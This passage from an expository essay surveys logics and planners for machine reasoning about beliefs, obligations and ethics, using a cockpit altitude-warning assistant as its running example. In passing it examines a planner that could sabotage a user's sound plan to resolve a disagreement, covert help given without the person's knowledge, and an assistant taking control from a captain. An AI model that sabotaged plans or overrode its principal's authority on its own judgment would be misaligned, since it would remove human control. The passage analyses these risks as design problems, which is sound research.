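At first, both children are observing the marble. When Sally leaves, her belief that it is in the basket is still true, but only by luck. When Anne moves the marble, Sally's belief becomes false. The program derives this from the rule that when a fact changes, a true mere belief about it becomes false and a false one becomes true. A pilot can similarly end up with a false belief about her altitude if she sets the altimeter correctly and then flies into an area of lower pressure without readjusting it.

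A harder version of the story tests nested belief. Sally looks back through the window and sees the marble in the box, but Anne doesn't notice her. Sally now knows where the marble is, while Anne believes that Sally still thinks it is in the basket. Engesser and colleagues' program handles this version too. Researchers have also formalised the basic false-belief task in the family of calculi to which DCEC belongs.

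### Planning towards a belief

When a planner's states include beliefs, its goals can specify what people should or should not believe. The father in Bolander's example wants the present to be a surprise, so he adds the goal that his daughter does not know he has it. If she is at home and would see him wrapping it there, the planner will produce a plan in which he wraps it at the post office.

The same change fixes the cockpit warning. The designer can now give it an effect on the captain's belief and describe what she does as a result:

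```
ACTION:   Inform(assistant, captain, BelowMinimum)
PRECOND:  B(assistant, BelowMinimum)
EFFECT:   B(captain, BelowMinimum)

ACTION:   Climb(captain)
PRECOND:  Flying(captain) and B(captain, BelowMinimum)
EFFECT:   not BelowMinimum
```

(The times are left out for brevity.) The planner can now find the plan in which the assistant informs the captain and she climbs. This works only for the mistaken captain. The deliberate one already believes she is below the minimum, so the description wrongly predicts that she is about to climb without being warned. To predict her behavior correctly, the program also has to represent what she intends.

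Plans of this kind often need to branch. The father doesn't know which of two post offices has the parcel, so his best plan is to try the first and continue to the second only if the parcel isn't there. Bolander requires the condition at each branch to concern what the planning agent will know at that point. The father can't follow "if the parcel is at the first office, go there" because he doesn't know where the parcel is. Similarly, the assistant can't follow "if the captain is mistaken, take control", but it can follow "if the captain has not replied within five seconds, repeat the warning", because it will know whether the captain has replied.

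### How hard the search becomes

In classical planning, a problem with a fixed number of facts has a fixed number of states, so a search will eventually end. In dynamic epistemic logic, the number of states has no limit, because actions can keep adding worlds and beliefs about beliefs can keep getting deeper. As a result, whether a plan exists is undecidable, meaning that no program can answer correctly in finite time for every problem. Bolander reports that this holds even with only two agents and actions that change what the agents know but not physical facts.

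Researchers have therefore looked for restrictions that make the question easier:

| What the actions may contain | Difficulty of deciding whether a plan exists |
|---|---|
| Anything dynamic epistemic logic can express | Undecidable |
| Preconditions about physical facts only | Decidable, but the known bound on running time rises steeply with each level of nesting in the goal |
| The same, with no physical effects | PSPACE-complete, the same class as classical planning |
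| Certain simple actions, such as public and private announcements | NP-complete, generally thought to be easier |

PSPACE-complete problems need only a moderate amount of memory, but in the worst case they may take a very long time to solve. Undecidability means that no planner can be guaranteed to solve every problem, though a cockpit planner may still solve a small one.

A practical alternative is to translate beliefs into ordinary facts and leave the search to an ordinary planner, as Miller, Pearce and Sonenberg do. Several research groups use a planner called RP-MEP for this. The designer chooses which agent's point of view the planner will take and how deeply beliefs can be nested. The program then creates a separate fact for every belief statement within that depth, so "Bob believes the door is open" becomes a label with no internal structure, like "the door is open". It also generates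 the extra effects that keep the labels consistent. If someone tells Bob a secret, for example, the program adds "Bob believes the secret" and deletes "Bob believes the secret is false".

The translation is possible because RP-MEP does not allow "or" inside a belief. It can record that the father considers each post office possible, but not that he believes the parcel is at one or the other. The number of labels also grows exponentially with the depth of nested beliefs. In *Explaining the Plans of Agents via Theory of Mind*, Shvo, Klassen and McIlraith measured how long the planner took to correct people's misconceptions in several test domains. Going from two levels of belief to three raised the average time from 1.3 to 4.5 seconds in one domain and from 42 to 59 seconds in another, which is a long delay when an aircraft is 500 feet too low.

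Engesser and colleagues achieve the same complexity as classical planning in a different way. Their two questions about each belief produce logically independent statements, as long as agents' beliefs about their own beliefs are excluded. The program can therefore treat these statements as ordinary facts without extra rules to keep them consistent. Their planner also handles the mistaken captain. An action called "start observing" replaces any false belief about a fact with an observation of it, so she is never left without a possible world.

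They achieve this by assuming that knowledge comes only from observation, that beliefs never fade, and that nesting stops at two levels. The only actions that directly affect people's minds are starting and ceasing to observe something, so a designer would have to treat a spoken warning as an observation, and the captain could not distrust it. Engesser and colleagues also acknowledge that if one agent can see that another is not observing a fact, it automatically knows whether the other's belief about that fact is true, false or missing. An assistant that saw the captain hadn't checked her true altitude could not be uncertain about what she thought it was.

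### Correcting other people's plans

Pollack wanted question-answering programs to recognise when a user's plan depended on a false belief. *Resolving Misconceptions about the Plans of Agents via Theory of Mind* (Shvo, Klassen and McIlraith, 2022) shows how a planner can do this. In its main example, Bob is looking for a medical kit that he thinks is in room A. Alice, who may be a robot or a virtual assistant, believes it is in room B.

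Alice first plans from Bob's beliefs and predicts that he will go to room A and pick up the kit. The program then works backwards through this plan to find what must be true at the start for it to succeed, namely that Bob is in the hall and the kit is in room A. Alice believes this condition is false, but she also believes that Bob thinks it is true. Shvo and colleagues call such a mismatch a discrepancy and give the planner the goal of removing it. In the resulting one-step plan, Alice tells Bob that the kit is not in room A.

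However, requiring only that beliefs agree is dangerous. Suppose a planning system has a good plan that its user wrongly thinks will fail. The system could remove the discrepancy by sabotaging the plan, since both would then believe that it will fail. Shvo and colleagues therefore let the designer specify whose view should prevail. Either the other person's belief changes to match Alice's, or Alice changes the world to match the other person's belief.

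Both kinds of solution can be legitimate, and the choice between them is partly ethical. In another test, Bob wants to tell one colleague a secret without a second colleague hearing. He thinks the door between their rooms is closed, but it is open. Alice can tell him it is open or close it herself. Both plans take one step, and according to the appendix to *Resolving Misconceptions*, the planner chose whichever action came earlier in the input file. Telling Bob leaves the decision to him, whereas closing the door helps him without his knowledge. In the cockpit, the assistant could likewise climb until the captain is above the minimum, as she believes she is, but she would still have the wrong pressure setting for the next descent.

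To test whether people benefit from such corrections, Shvo and colleagues recruited 40 participants online and asked them to imagine being in an emergency team with a virtual assistant. The participants were first given the wrong location for a supply tent, and none chose the correct destination from four options. After the assistant told them the true location, all 40 did. In a second scenario, they had to predict where a teammate would go, without knowing that the teammate's communication device was broken and would not receive their message. At first, none predicted correctly according to the description of the results, but 5% did according to the accompanying statistical test. After the assistant told them about the broken device, 95% were right.

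An earlier study of 36 people, in *Explaining the Plans of Agents*, had similar results for the participants' own plans, with correct answers rising from none to 97%. For the teammate's plan, the paper reports 80% correct afterwards in its text but 72% in its test. The assistant in that study told people what the teammate did not know, while in the later study it told them about the broken device. The later study's higher score might mean that people find a cause easier to use than a report of someone's belief, but the two studies were not designed to test this.

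These results show that people can understand and use the messages. They are weak evidence that modelling beliefs is worth the added complexity, because neither study compared the assistant with a simpler one that announced every relevant fact to everybody. The researchers also planted the participants' false beliefs, so the assistant never had to work out what anyone thought. In the planner's model, people also believe whatever the assistant tells them.

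### Preferences about beliefs, and side effects on them

Often a plan can succeed whatever people end up believing, but it would be better if they believed certain things. Klassen, Muise and McIlraith, in *Towards Human-Aware AI via Planning with Epistemic Preferences*, give the example of someone who changes a bank password and would prefer that other people not find out. Their planner looks for a plan that achieves the goal and satisfies as many such preferences as possible, weighted by importance.

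The tests used four kinds of preference, which a program can generate automatically for every person and every fact. In one problem, eight agents start with secrets and can move around and make true or false announcements. Ignoring preferences, reaching the goal took a four-step plan.

| The planner prefers that agents... | Steps in the plan | Preferences satisfied, out of 128 |
|---|---|---|
| believe what is true | 19 | 63 |
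| believe what is false | 16 | 51 |
| do not rule a statement out | 6 | 118 |
| believe a statement, true or not | 9 | 40 |

The list includes each statement and its denial, and nobody can believe both, so the maximum is 64 in every row except the third. The planner came within one of the maximum when the preferences were for true beliefs, and it was also fairly good at spreading false ones. With a search limit of 30 seconds, it found a plan that satisfied only 40 of the preferences in the last row. The 19-step plan from the first row would have satisfied at least 63 of them, because anyone who believes a true statement also believes a statement.

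The assumptions about listeners also matter, and neither rule that Klassen and colleagues used describes a real captain very well. In this problem, agents believe an announcement only if it doesn't contradict what they already think, so the mistaken captain would ignore the warning. In their other set of problems, nearby agents believe whatever they hear.

A planner can use preferences about beliefs to deal with epistemic side effects, which are changes in what people know or believe that a plan causes without aiming at them. The best-known side effects in AI safety are physical, such as a robot breaking a vase because nobody told it to go around. In Klassen and colleagues' epistemic example, a household robot rearranges the kitchen cupboards, and the person who lives there no longer knows where things are. Like Sally, that person may keep looking in the old place. A planner that checks only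 for physical damage would miss this problem. One remedy is to add a preference against each possible side effect, so that the robot puts things back or says where they are now.

But a general preference for true beliefs would be too crude, because the robot would reveal the father's surprise and the new bank password. Such a preference would also encourage a lot of talking. The plan in the table grew from four steps to 19, and a crew in the middle of a descent has little attention to spare. The designer still has to decide whose beliefs matter, and about what. Klassen and colleagues' planner also works from one agent's point of view, so a belief counts as true if it matches what that agent believes. If the assistant had the wrong altitude, the planner would count talking the captain out of a correct belief as a success.

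## How a machine represents obligations

The planner informs the captain only because its designer gave it the goal of getting the aircraft above the minimum altitude. Without that goal, it would have no more reason to warn her than to stay silent, however well it modeled her beliefs. If the assistant has a duty to warn, the program must store that duty in a form that still makes sense after a breach. An assistant that wrongly stayed silent at 2,400 feet still ought to do something at 2,300. Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, offers several such forms.

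### True in every acceptable world

Most work in the field starts from standard deontic logic, which descends from a system the philosopher G. H. von Wright published in 1951. It has one basic operator, O, read as "it ought to be the case that". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) explains the operator through possible worlds, some of which are acceptable from the standpoint of the actual world. A statement is obligatory if it is true in all the acceptable worlds, permissible if it is true in at least one, and forbidden if it is true in none. The actual world need not be acceptable, so the logic can represent people breaching their duties.

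Three rules of the system matter here:

```
NO CONFLICT:    from O(p), infer not O(not p)
DISTRIBUTION:   from O(if p then q) and O(p), infer O(q)
INHERITANCE:    if q follows logically from p, then from O(p) infer O(q)
```

The first holds because there is always at least one acceptable world, and a statement and its denial can't both be true in the same world. Inheritance gives sensible results in some cases and odd ones in others. If the assistant ought to warn the captain and log the error, then it ought to warn the captain. But "she posts the letter" also implies "she posts the letter or burns it", so if she has a duty to post the letter, she also has a duty to post it or burn it, which she could apparently fulfil by burning it.

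### What to do after a breach

In the acceptable worlds, everyone has done what they should, so these worlds are a poor guide for someone who has not. Roderick Chisholm drew attention to this problem in 1963, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* works through a version about a promise. On Monday, a woman promises to help a friend on Friday. She sees this friend every Saturday. She ought to keep her promise, and it ought to be that if she keeps it, she does not apologise on Saturday. If she doesn't keep it, she ought to apologise. In fact, she doesn't keep it.

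These four statements seem perfectly compatible. In standard deontic logic they lead to a contradiction:

```
1.  O(keep)
2.  O(if keep then not apologise)
3.  if not keep, then O(apologise)
4.  not keep
5.  O(not apologise)         from 1 and 2, by distribution
6.  O(apologise)             from 3 and 4
7.  not O(not apologise)     from 6, by no conflict; contradicts 5
```

The operator stands in a different place in lines 2 and 3. Writing both lines the same way removes the contradiction, but the rewritten line adds nothing because it already follows from another line. Suppose line 3 becomes O(if not keep then apologise). Logicians count "if not p, then q" as true whenever p is true, so the new line holds in every world where she keeps her promise, and it therefore follows from line 1. By the same reasoning, line 1 also implies that it ought to be that if she breaks her promise, she insults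 her friend. If line 2 instead becomes "if keep, then O(not apologise)", it follows from line 4 alone.

Another option is to give up the rule against conflicting duties. But the remaining rules then make everything obligatory as soon as two duties conflict. They also imply that someone who breaks a promise ought both to keep it and to apologise for breaking it, a result known as the pragmatic oddity.

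The altimeter assistant will encounter this pattern on the flights when the crew needs it. The aircraft ought to stay above 2,500 feet. It ought to be that if the aircraft stays above 2,500 feet, the assistant gives no warning, since false alarms distract the crew. If the aircraft goes below that height, the assistant ought to warn the captain. The aircraft has gone below that height. A program that stored these statements in standard deontic logic would derive both that the assistant ought to warn the captain and that it ought not to.

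### Obligations with a condition built in

The usual remedy is a two-place operator, O(q / p), which means that q is obligatory given p. The ordinary rules for "if" do not apply to it. On one common reading, q must be true in the best worlds where p is true. In the best worlds where the woman breaks her promise, she apologises, though these worlds are still worse than the ones where she keeps it.

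A program also needs to know when it may drop the condition and conclude that q is simply obligatory. In the version by Carmo and Jones (2002), which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as perhaps the most sophisticated, the program may do so only once the condition is settled. Once the woman has decided not to help on Friday, it follows that she actually ought to apologise, and that ideally she ought to keep her promise and not apologise. These conclusions don't clash, because "actually ought" and "ideally ought" are separate operators. The ideal duty also records that she has done something wrong.

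One objection in the encyclopedia is that "ought" does not seem to have two meanings here. The duty to keep the promise and the duty to apologise look like the same kind of duty, in force at different times. It is also unclear which of the two operators should guide action. A planner could act on actual duties and use ideal ones only to record breaches, but a person deciding on Monday whether to keep the promise surely needs the ideal duty as a guide. Adding a second place to the operator does not remove every difficulty either, since Van der Torre and Tan analyse contrary-to-duty paradoxes that also arise in two-place systems.

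### From a duty to an intention

The deontic cognitive event calculus, DCEC, has a conditional operator with extra slots for the agent and the time. For the cockpit, a designer could write:

```
O(assistant, t, BelowMinimum, Warn(assistant, captain))
```

This means that if the aircraft is below the minimum at time t, the assistant ought to warn the captain at that time. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord claim that their operator avoids the standard contradictions of deontic logic, but they do not prove this in their paper on double effect. Their published grammar allows only an action, or the omission of one, in the operator's last slot. In their runaway trolley example, however, they fill that slot with an outcome: neither of two people on the track dies.

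A duty on file does not yet move a program to do anything. DCEC bridges the gap with a rule that Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Ghosh (2018), in *One Formalization of Virtue Ethics via Learning*, print as follows, apart from the letters:

```
FROM:   B(a, t, P)
        B(a, t, O(a, t, P, Q))
        O(a, t, P, Q)
INFER:  K(a, t, I(a, t, Q))
```

The appendix to the double-effect paper has the same three premises: the agent believes that the condition holds, believes that it has the duty, and actually has the duty. The agent then intends to do what the duty requires, and knows that it intends this. The condition does not have to be true. If the satellite receiver fails and the assistant wrongly believes the aircraft is low, the assistant will intend to warn the captain of a danger that does not exist. But if the assistant wrongly believes that it has a duty, the rule produces no intention from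 that belief, because the duty must be real.

Applied to people, the rule implies that anyone who recognises a duty intends to fulfil it, however frightened, lazy or tempted they are. Under another rule in the 2018 paper, an agent later perceives whatever it intends. In DCEC, perceiving something implies knowing it, and knowing it implies that it is true. Together, these rules mean that agents always fulfil the duties they recognise. Govindarajulu and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out agents who fail to carry out their intentions. Researchers have used other dialects of DCEC to study such failures, including akrasia, which is giving in to a temptation to violate one's principles.

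The assumption is a reasonable design requirement for the assistant, since nobody wants a machine that recognises a duty and ignores it. But using it to predict the captain's behaviour could be fatal, because the assistant would infer that if she knows she is too low and knows she ought to climb, she is certain to climb. The rule also has no way to rank duties, so the assistant would intend to fulfil two duties even when it can't fulfil both.

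### How an event creates a duty

In the trolley example, the designer writes in the duty to save the two people. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord would have preferred the agent to derive it from something more basic. One possible source is an event, such as making a promise or borrowing a car.

Kalala, Kiringa and Yeap (2026), in *Obligation-Producing Actions in Situation Calculus*, describe how actions can create duties for the agent who performs them. The situation calculus is a logical language in which each situation is a history of the actions so far. In their example, anyone who unlocks a door must then get it locked again, and anyone who locks it must notify the manager:

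| Time | Action | Duty afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Go to the door | None |
| 30 | Unlock the door | Get the door locked |
| 40 | Lock the door | Notify the manager |
| 50 | Notify the manager | None |

As in standard deontic logic, every situation has a set of acceptable alternatives, and whatever is true in all of them is obligatory. Going to a door, for example, carries the alternatives forward without changing any duty. Unlocking the door leaves only alternatives in which it is locked, so locking it becomes obligatory. The duty persists until some action ends it, just as facts do in STRIPS. Kalala and colleagues have legal contracts in mind, where paying a fine should end the duty to pay it without affecting the person's other contracts.

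Kalala and colleagues' treatment of how duties end seems flawed. When the agent notifies the manager, they keep only the alternatives in which the manager has not heard. This ends the duty to notify him, but they define whatever is true in every alternative as obligatory, so the agent would now have a duty to leave him uninformed. Keeping some alternatives in which he has heard and some in which he has not would avoid this. They also leave contrary-to-duty obligations, which arise when another duty is violated, to future work. In their model, someone who unlocks the door and goes home still has a duty to get it locked, but acquires no duty to report the lapse.

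In the cockpit, the assistant acquires a duty because the captain set the altimeter wrongly and the assistant found out.

### Duties that depend on knowledge

Uma is a doctor whose neighbour Sam is ill. She doesn't know this, so she has no duty to treat him yet. Sam's daughter Ann knows, and her duty is to tell Uma. Once she has done so, Uma ought to treat Sam or perhaps call an ambulance. Pacuit, Parikh and Cogan, in *The Logic of Knowledge Based Obligation*, derive these duties from the value of each way events could unfold:

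| | Uma treats Sam | Uma does not treat Sam |
|---|---|---|
| **Sam is ill** | 1 | 0 |
| **Sam is well** | 1 | 2 |

(The value in the bottom left is 1 because offering to treat a healthy man is embarrassing.)

They call an action good if every best continuation of events includes it. An agent has a duty to perform an action if only that agent can perform it and the agent knows it is good. Before Ann speaks, Uma cannot rule out either row of the table. Treating Sam is better in the top row but worse in the bottom one, so she doesn't know that it is good. Ann's message rules out the bottom row and gives Uma the duty to treat him. Ann has seen that Sam, her father, is sick. Uma treats him in all the best continuations, but only if Ann tells her, so Ann has a duty to do so.

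For this to work, Uma must trust Ann to tell the truth, and Ann must expect Uma to act. Pacuit and colleagues ensure both by assuming that everyone is ethical, that everyone knows this, that everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. This extends DCEC's assumption of willpower from each agent separately to the whole community.

Under their definition, an agent can never lose a duty by learning something. New information only rules out possibilities, and an action that was best in all of them is still best in those that remain. Yet people do lose duties this way. Suppose Uma is about to inject a patient with the drug that normally works best, and nurse Rebecca knows the patient is allergic to it. Pacuit and colleagues say Uma has a default duty to give the usual drug, meaning that it is the right choice in the histories she finds most plausible. When Rebecca tells her about the allergy,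 Uma rules out those histories, and her duty is now to give a different drug.

Rebecca's duty to speak depends on a nested belief, since she knows that Uma believes she should give the usual drug. An assistant is in a similar position when it knows that the captain trusts a wrongly set altimeter.

The definition has a serious gap when the most sensible choice is a compromise. In the miners' case, leaving both shafts open is never the best act, so under the definition the rescuers have no duty to do it, even though it is the only responsible choice.

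Requiring that only one agent can perform the action also means that a group can have a duty that none of its members has. Pacuit and colleagues apply this requirement to the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York in 1964. According to the account they quote, at least 38 people heard or saw part of the attack, but about 35 minutes passed before anyone called the police. Any of the neighbours could have called, so on this analysis none of them had even a default duty to do so, although as a group they ought to have acted. It is hard to accept that no individual ought to have called, though the analysis may help explain why nobody did for so long. In a cockpit with two pilots and a machine assistant, the designer can avoid this problem by giving the assistant the duty to warn, whether or not a pilot could also speak up.

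### The guard who ought to know

Ignorance does not always excuse. If a hospital patient is having a heart attack, Pacuit and colleagues note, the hospital can't say that it did not know, because it has an obligation to be aware of the patient's condition. Combining standard deontic logic with a logic of knowledge turns such duties into a paradox, which Lennart Åqvist described in 1967. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Paradox of Epistemic Obligation*, somebody is robbing a bank, and Jones, the guard, ought to know it:

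```
1.  robbery
2.  O(K(Jones, robbery))
3.  if K(Jones, robbery), then robbery     only truths can count as knowledge
4.  O(robbery)                             from 2 and 3, by inheritance
```

If Jones knows about the robbery in every acceptable world, then every acceptable world contains a robbery, which would imply that the robbery ought to happen. In the cockpit, the captain's duty to know that she is too low would likewise imply that she ought to be too low. A planner that tried to make every obligatory statement true might then keep the aircraft too low.

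Replacing knowledge with belief blocks the inference, because people can believe falsehoods. But the bank also ought not to be robbed, so Jones would now be obliged to believe in a robbery that was not happening.

In *Need to Know*, Hulstijn proposes a better repair, in which the duty is to know the answer to a question. Jones ought to know whether anybody is robbing the bank. If there is no robbery, he can fulfil that duty by knowing that there is none, so nothing follows about whether a robbery ought to occur. If there is a robbery, he fulfils the duty only by knowing about it. Hulstijn recommends the resulting logic for access control, where an organisation has to specify what a person in a given role needs to know.

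A two-place operator can also avoid the problem by stating the obligation under a condition: given that there is a robbery, Jones ought to know about it. The old inference then yields at most that, given a robbery, there ought to be a robbery. This sounds odd, but it is harmless if the operator only compares worlds in which the robbery is already happening, because it then doesn't imply that anyone should rob the bank.

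Other repairs change the logic more deeply. Li's *The Logic of Epistemic Obligation and Two-dimensional Semantics* uses a semantics that evaluates statements relative to two worlds at once. PhilArchive's *Results for 'paradox of epistemic obligation'*, a list of papers with summaries, includes Åqvist's own 2014 solution, which uses a logic of time and inevitability. It also lists a short paper by Shaffer (2022), who argues that knowledge has features outside the knower about which nobody can have obligations. On that view, Jones can have a duty to watch the monitors, but his duties don't cover whether there is a robbery for him to know about.

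Hulstijn's repair is the most convenient for the assistant. The duty "The assistant ought to know whether the aircraft is below 2,500 feet" makes sense throughout the descent, even while the aircraft is still above that height.

### When the assistant must warn, and when it must act

A designer could combine these ideas in a few rules for the altimeter case:

| Condition | The assistant's duty |
|---|---|
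| The aircraft is descending | Know whether it is below 2,500 feet |
| The aircraft is below 2,500 feet | Warn the captain |
| Five seconds have passed without a reply | Repeat the warning |
| The captain has not responded, and there is only just time to avoid the ground | Take control and climb |

DCEC and the logic of Pacuit and colleagues differ over when the duty to warn begins. In DCEC, the conditional duty exists from the start, its condition becomes true as soon as the aircraft passes 2,500 feet, and the assistant forms an intention when it believes this has happened. In the logic of Pacuit and colleagues, the duty begins only when the assistant knows that the aircraft has passed that altitude. If the assistant stopped checking the altitude for 20 seconds, it would not breach a duty to warn during that time under their logic. It would, however, breach the duty in the first row of the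 table, so a designer who wants to hold the assistant to account needs to include that duty too.

The knowledge-based definition is also too weak for warnings. A warning helps the mistaken captain but doesn't improve the best continuation for the deliberate one, who already knows her altitude. So an assistant that can't tell which captain is flying doesn't know that a warning is good. If it finds the deliberate captain more plausible, it doesn't even have a default duty to warn. The rule in the second row avoids this problem by making the duty depend only on the altitude.

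Taking control requires a stricter condition, because the assistant ordinarily ought to leave the controls to the captain. Suppose the aircraft is at 2,000 feet and descending by 10 feet a second, and the highest ground ahead is at 1,500 feet. It will descend to that height in 50 seconds. If the assistant needs 10 seconds to stop the descent, it has 40 seconds to warn the captain, repeat the warning and listen for an answer. If she is still silent after that, the assistant has a duty to take control. If there were only 10 seconds left at the start, it would have that duty immediately.

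The table has no rule for a captain who replies that she knows how low she is and keeps descending. She no longer needs a warning, and because she has replied, the condition in the last row is false. If the assistant still calculates that she will hit the ground, it has reasons both to leave her in control and to take over. A designer could write a conditional obligation for either choice, but would first have to decide how to weigh the risk of a crash against the captain's authority over the flight.

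## Judging a plan by its harms, its rules and its intentions

A designer could settle the conflict between the risk of a crash and the captain's authority by giving each a number. Suppose that overriding the captain counts as 10 points of harm, a crash as 10,000, and taking control removes the risk. The assistant should then take control whenever the chance of a crash is above one in a thousand. This calculation doesn't refer to anyone's beliefs or intentions, and planners can judge quite complicated plans this way.

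A single score has problems, though. Kolker, Dennis and colleagues point out in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) that if an injury counts as −10 and a death as −100, ten injuries are as bad as one death, which is hard to accept. Scores that combine task goals with ethical ones are also difficult to adjust, because a small change to one number can cause a large change in behaviour.

### A task with moral limits

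Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein, in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making* (2021), keep the task and the ethics apart. They describe the task as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each step. A solution is a policy, which gives an action for every state. The planner looks for the best policy among those that pass a separate moral test:

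```
MAXIMISE:     the expected reward of the policy
SUBJECT TO:   the policy passes the moral test
```

They tried this on a simulated self-driving car that makes three trips across a town. The reward depends on journey time, so the last column shows roughly how much slower the car was on each trip than a car with no moral test.

| Moral test | What the policy must do | Cost on the three trips |
|---|---|---|
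| Divine command | Never enter a forbidden state, such as speeding, or driving at the limit among many pedestrians | 21%, 22%, 28% |
| Prima facie duties | Keep the expected penalty for neglected duties within a tolerance (here the loosest one tested) | 8%, 7%, 19% |
| Virtue ethics, cautious | Do only what a cautious model driver did in the same state | 21%, 22%, 28% |
| Virtue ethics, cautious and proactive | The same, with model drivers who also avoid highways and crowded places | 41%, 94%, 30% |

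The first and third rows are identical because the tests for divine command theory and virtue ethics lead to the same speeds, even though the theories are very different. This version of virtue ethics leaves out motive and character. Svegliato and colleagues acknowledge that their tests are simplified.

They also asked seven planning and robotics experts to build the same moral requirements into the car in two ways. When the experts set a limit on neglected duties, they took 24 minutes on average and every policy met the requirements. When they changed the rewards instead, they took 45 minutes, and most of the policies either broke the requirements or made the car drive more slowly than necessary. This is encouraging, but the sample was tiny. The test also favored the first method, because one requirement was a limit on the expected number of violations, which a reward cannot express directly.

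Sometimes no policy passes the test. If one rule forbids overriding the captain and another forbids flying into a hill, the assistant may be unable to obey both. Svegliato and colleagues leave it to the developer to reconsider the design, but this doesn't help a crew when the conflict arises during a flight.

### Stealing insulin

Kolker and colleagues designed their planner to choose even when every option is open to objection. It uses hypothetical retrospection, a procedure from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. In this procedure, a person imagines looking back on a decision from each of its possible outcomes and asks whether the decision was defensible given what was foreseeable at the time.

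Their test case is an old dilemma. Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin through no fault of his own. His neighbour Carla has some, but he doesn't have permission to enter her house and take it. In the simplest version, a delivery will arrive in two hours:

| Hal's choice | What happens | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | Hal lives | 0.16 |
| Wait | Hal dies | 0.84 |
| Steal | Both live | 0.60 |
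| Steal | Only Hal dies | 0.15 |
| Steal | Only Carla dies | 0.15 |
| Steal | Both die | 0.10 |

If each death counts as −10, waiting scores −8.4 on average and stealing scores −5. A theory that counts only deaths therefore favours stealing, while a theory that forbids all theft favours waiting.

The planner treats an outcome as open to objection if another choice could have turned out better and also had better prospects beforehand. The second condition means that a reasonable gamble that fails is not open to objection. Under the theory that counts deaths, there is no objection if Hal steals the insulin and dies anyway, because stealing still had better prospects than waiting. There is an objection if he waits and dies, so waiting has a 0.84 chance of ending in an objection. Under the theory that forbids theft, every outcome of stealing is open to objection, so stealing has a probability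 of 1 of ending in one. When the two theories rank equally, the planner chooses the action with the lower probability of objection, and Hal waits. If the designer ranks saving lives above the ban on theft, the objection to stealing no longer applies and Hal steals.

This method avoids putting deaths and thefts on one scale, but it measures only how probable an objection is, so the objection that Hal let himself die counts no more than the objection that he took a neighbour's medicine.

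In a longer version, Hal has a 60% chance of dying every ten minutes without insulin and a 20% chance of being caught on the way to Carla's house. With equal weight on Hal's welfare, Carla's welfare and the ban on theft, the planner now chooses stealing. The ban raises the objection score from 0.109 to 0.237. The increase of 0.128 is the chance that Hal survives two ten-minute steps and avoids arrest (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.8). It seems Hal usually dies before he can take anything, so the ban applies to few outcomes. If the theory permits theft with compensation, Hal leaves a large sum of money and the score falls to 0.147.

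Each run took less than 60 milliseconds on a laptop, but the number of possible histories can grow exponentially. Kolker and colleagues recommend the method for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny.

These two systems show that a planner can handle risk, moral limits and disagreement between theories without representing anyone's mind. The designer labels physical acts as "theft" or "speeding". But such labels can't distinguish a theft from an honest mistake, as with the neighbour's parcel.

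### From single actions to whole plans

Judging actions one at a time can give the wrong answer about a plan. A surgeon's first cut only does damage, but it makes sense because of the steps that follow. *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019) therefore restates several ethical principles as tests of whole plans. The designer gives a moral value to each action and each fact, and the value of an outcome is the sum of the values of the facts that hold at the end.

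Two versions of the trolley problem illustrate the tests. In both, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one, a bystander can pull a switch that sends the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the other, the bystander can push a large man off a footbridge, and his body will stop the trolley. Both plans take one step, kill one person and save five.

| Principle | What the plan must satisfy | Switch | Push | Difficulty of checking |
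|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontology | No action in it is bad in itself | Allowed | Forbidden | Polynomial time |
| Utilitarianism | No reachable outcome is better | Allowed | Allowed | PSPACE-complete |
| Do no harm | Skipping steps would not avoid any harm that remains at the end | Forbidden | Forbidden | co-NP-complete |
| Asimov's first law | No other plan would avoid any harm that remains at the end | Forbidden | Forbidden | PSPACE-complete |
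| No instrumental harm | No harm is a means to the goal | Allowed | Forbidden | co-NP-complete |
| Double effect | Five conditions, including deontology and no instrumental harm | Allowed | Forbidden | co-NP-complete |

Deontology is the easiest to check because the program only has to look at each action once. Utilitarianism and Asimov's law require comparing the plan with everything else the agent could have done, which makes checking a plan as hard as planning. Asimov's law also forbids doing nothing in either case, because the bystander could have saved the five people who die.

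The "co-NP-complete" principles are hard for a different reason. A program can show that a plan violates the do-no-harm principle by finding one set of steps whose omission would avoid the harm. But to show that the plan complies, it may have to check every set of steps, and a plan with 20 steps has more than a million. Testing the omission of one step at a time isn't enough, because two steps may each be sufficient to cause the harm.

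Most of these tests check only for harm that remains at the end of the plan. A plan that injures someone and later heals the injury passes the do-no-harm test, unless the designer adds a permanent record of the injury.

Utilitarianism and the do-no-harm principle each treat the switch and the push alike. To distinguish them, a planner needs either a rule against pushing people or a way to tell whether the harm helps achieve the goal. The second option involves intention, because the goal is what the agent is trying to achieve.

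### The doctrine of double effect, clause by clause

The doctrine of double effect is a principle about acts that have both good and bad effects. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord automated it in DCEC and tested it on a smaller pair of trolley cases, with two people in danger and one person who would die in their place. Their program checks five clauses:

| Clause | Switch | Push |
|---|---|---|
| The action is not forbidden in itself | Pass | Pass |
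| The net good exceeds a threshold | Pass | Pass |
| The agent intends the good | Pass | Pass |
| The agent does not intend the harm | Pass | Pass |
| The harm is not a means to the good | Pass | Fail |

An action passes the first clause if the program cannot prove that the agent has a duty not to perform it. The designers gave the agent no rule against pushing people, so the push passes. In the model by Lindner and colleagues, pushing is bad in itself, so the push fails on two counts.

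For the second clause, each death counts as −1 and the threshold is 0.5. As printed, the formula adds the value of the facts that an action brings about and subtracts the value of those it ends. It leaves out deaths that the action prevents, and preventing deaths is the reason to pull the switch. However, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also simulated each case with and without the action, and found one death with it and two without it.

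In the informal version of the third clause, the agent intends only the good effects. The formula is less strict and requires the agent to intend at least one of them. The program derives this intention from the agent's duty to save the two people, using the rule that turns a recognised duty into an intention.

An agent passes the fourth clause if the program cannot prove that the agent intends any harm. The result depends entirely on what has been recorded, so a machine with a malicious aim that nobody has written down would pass.

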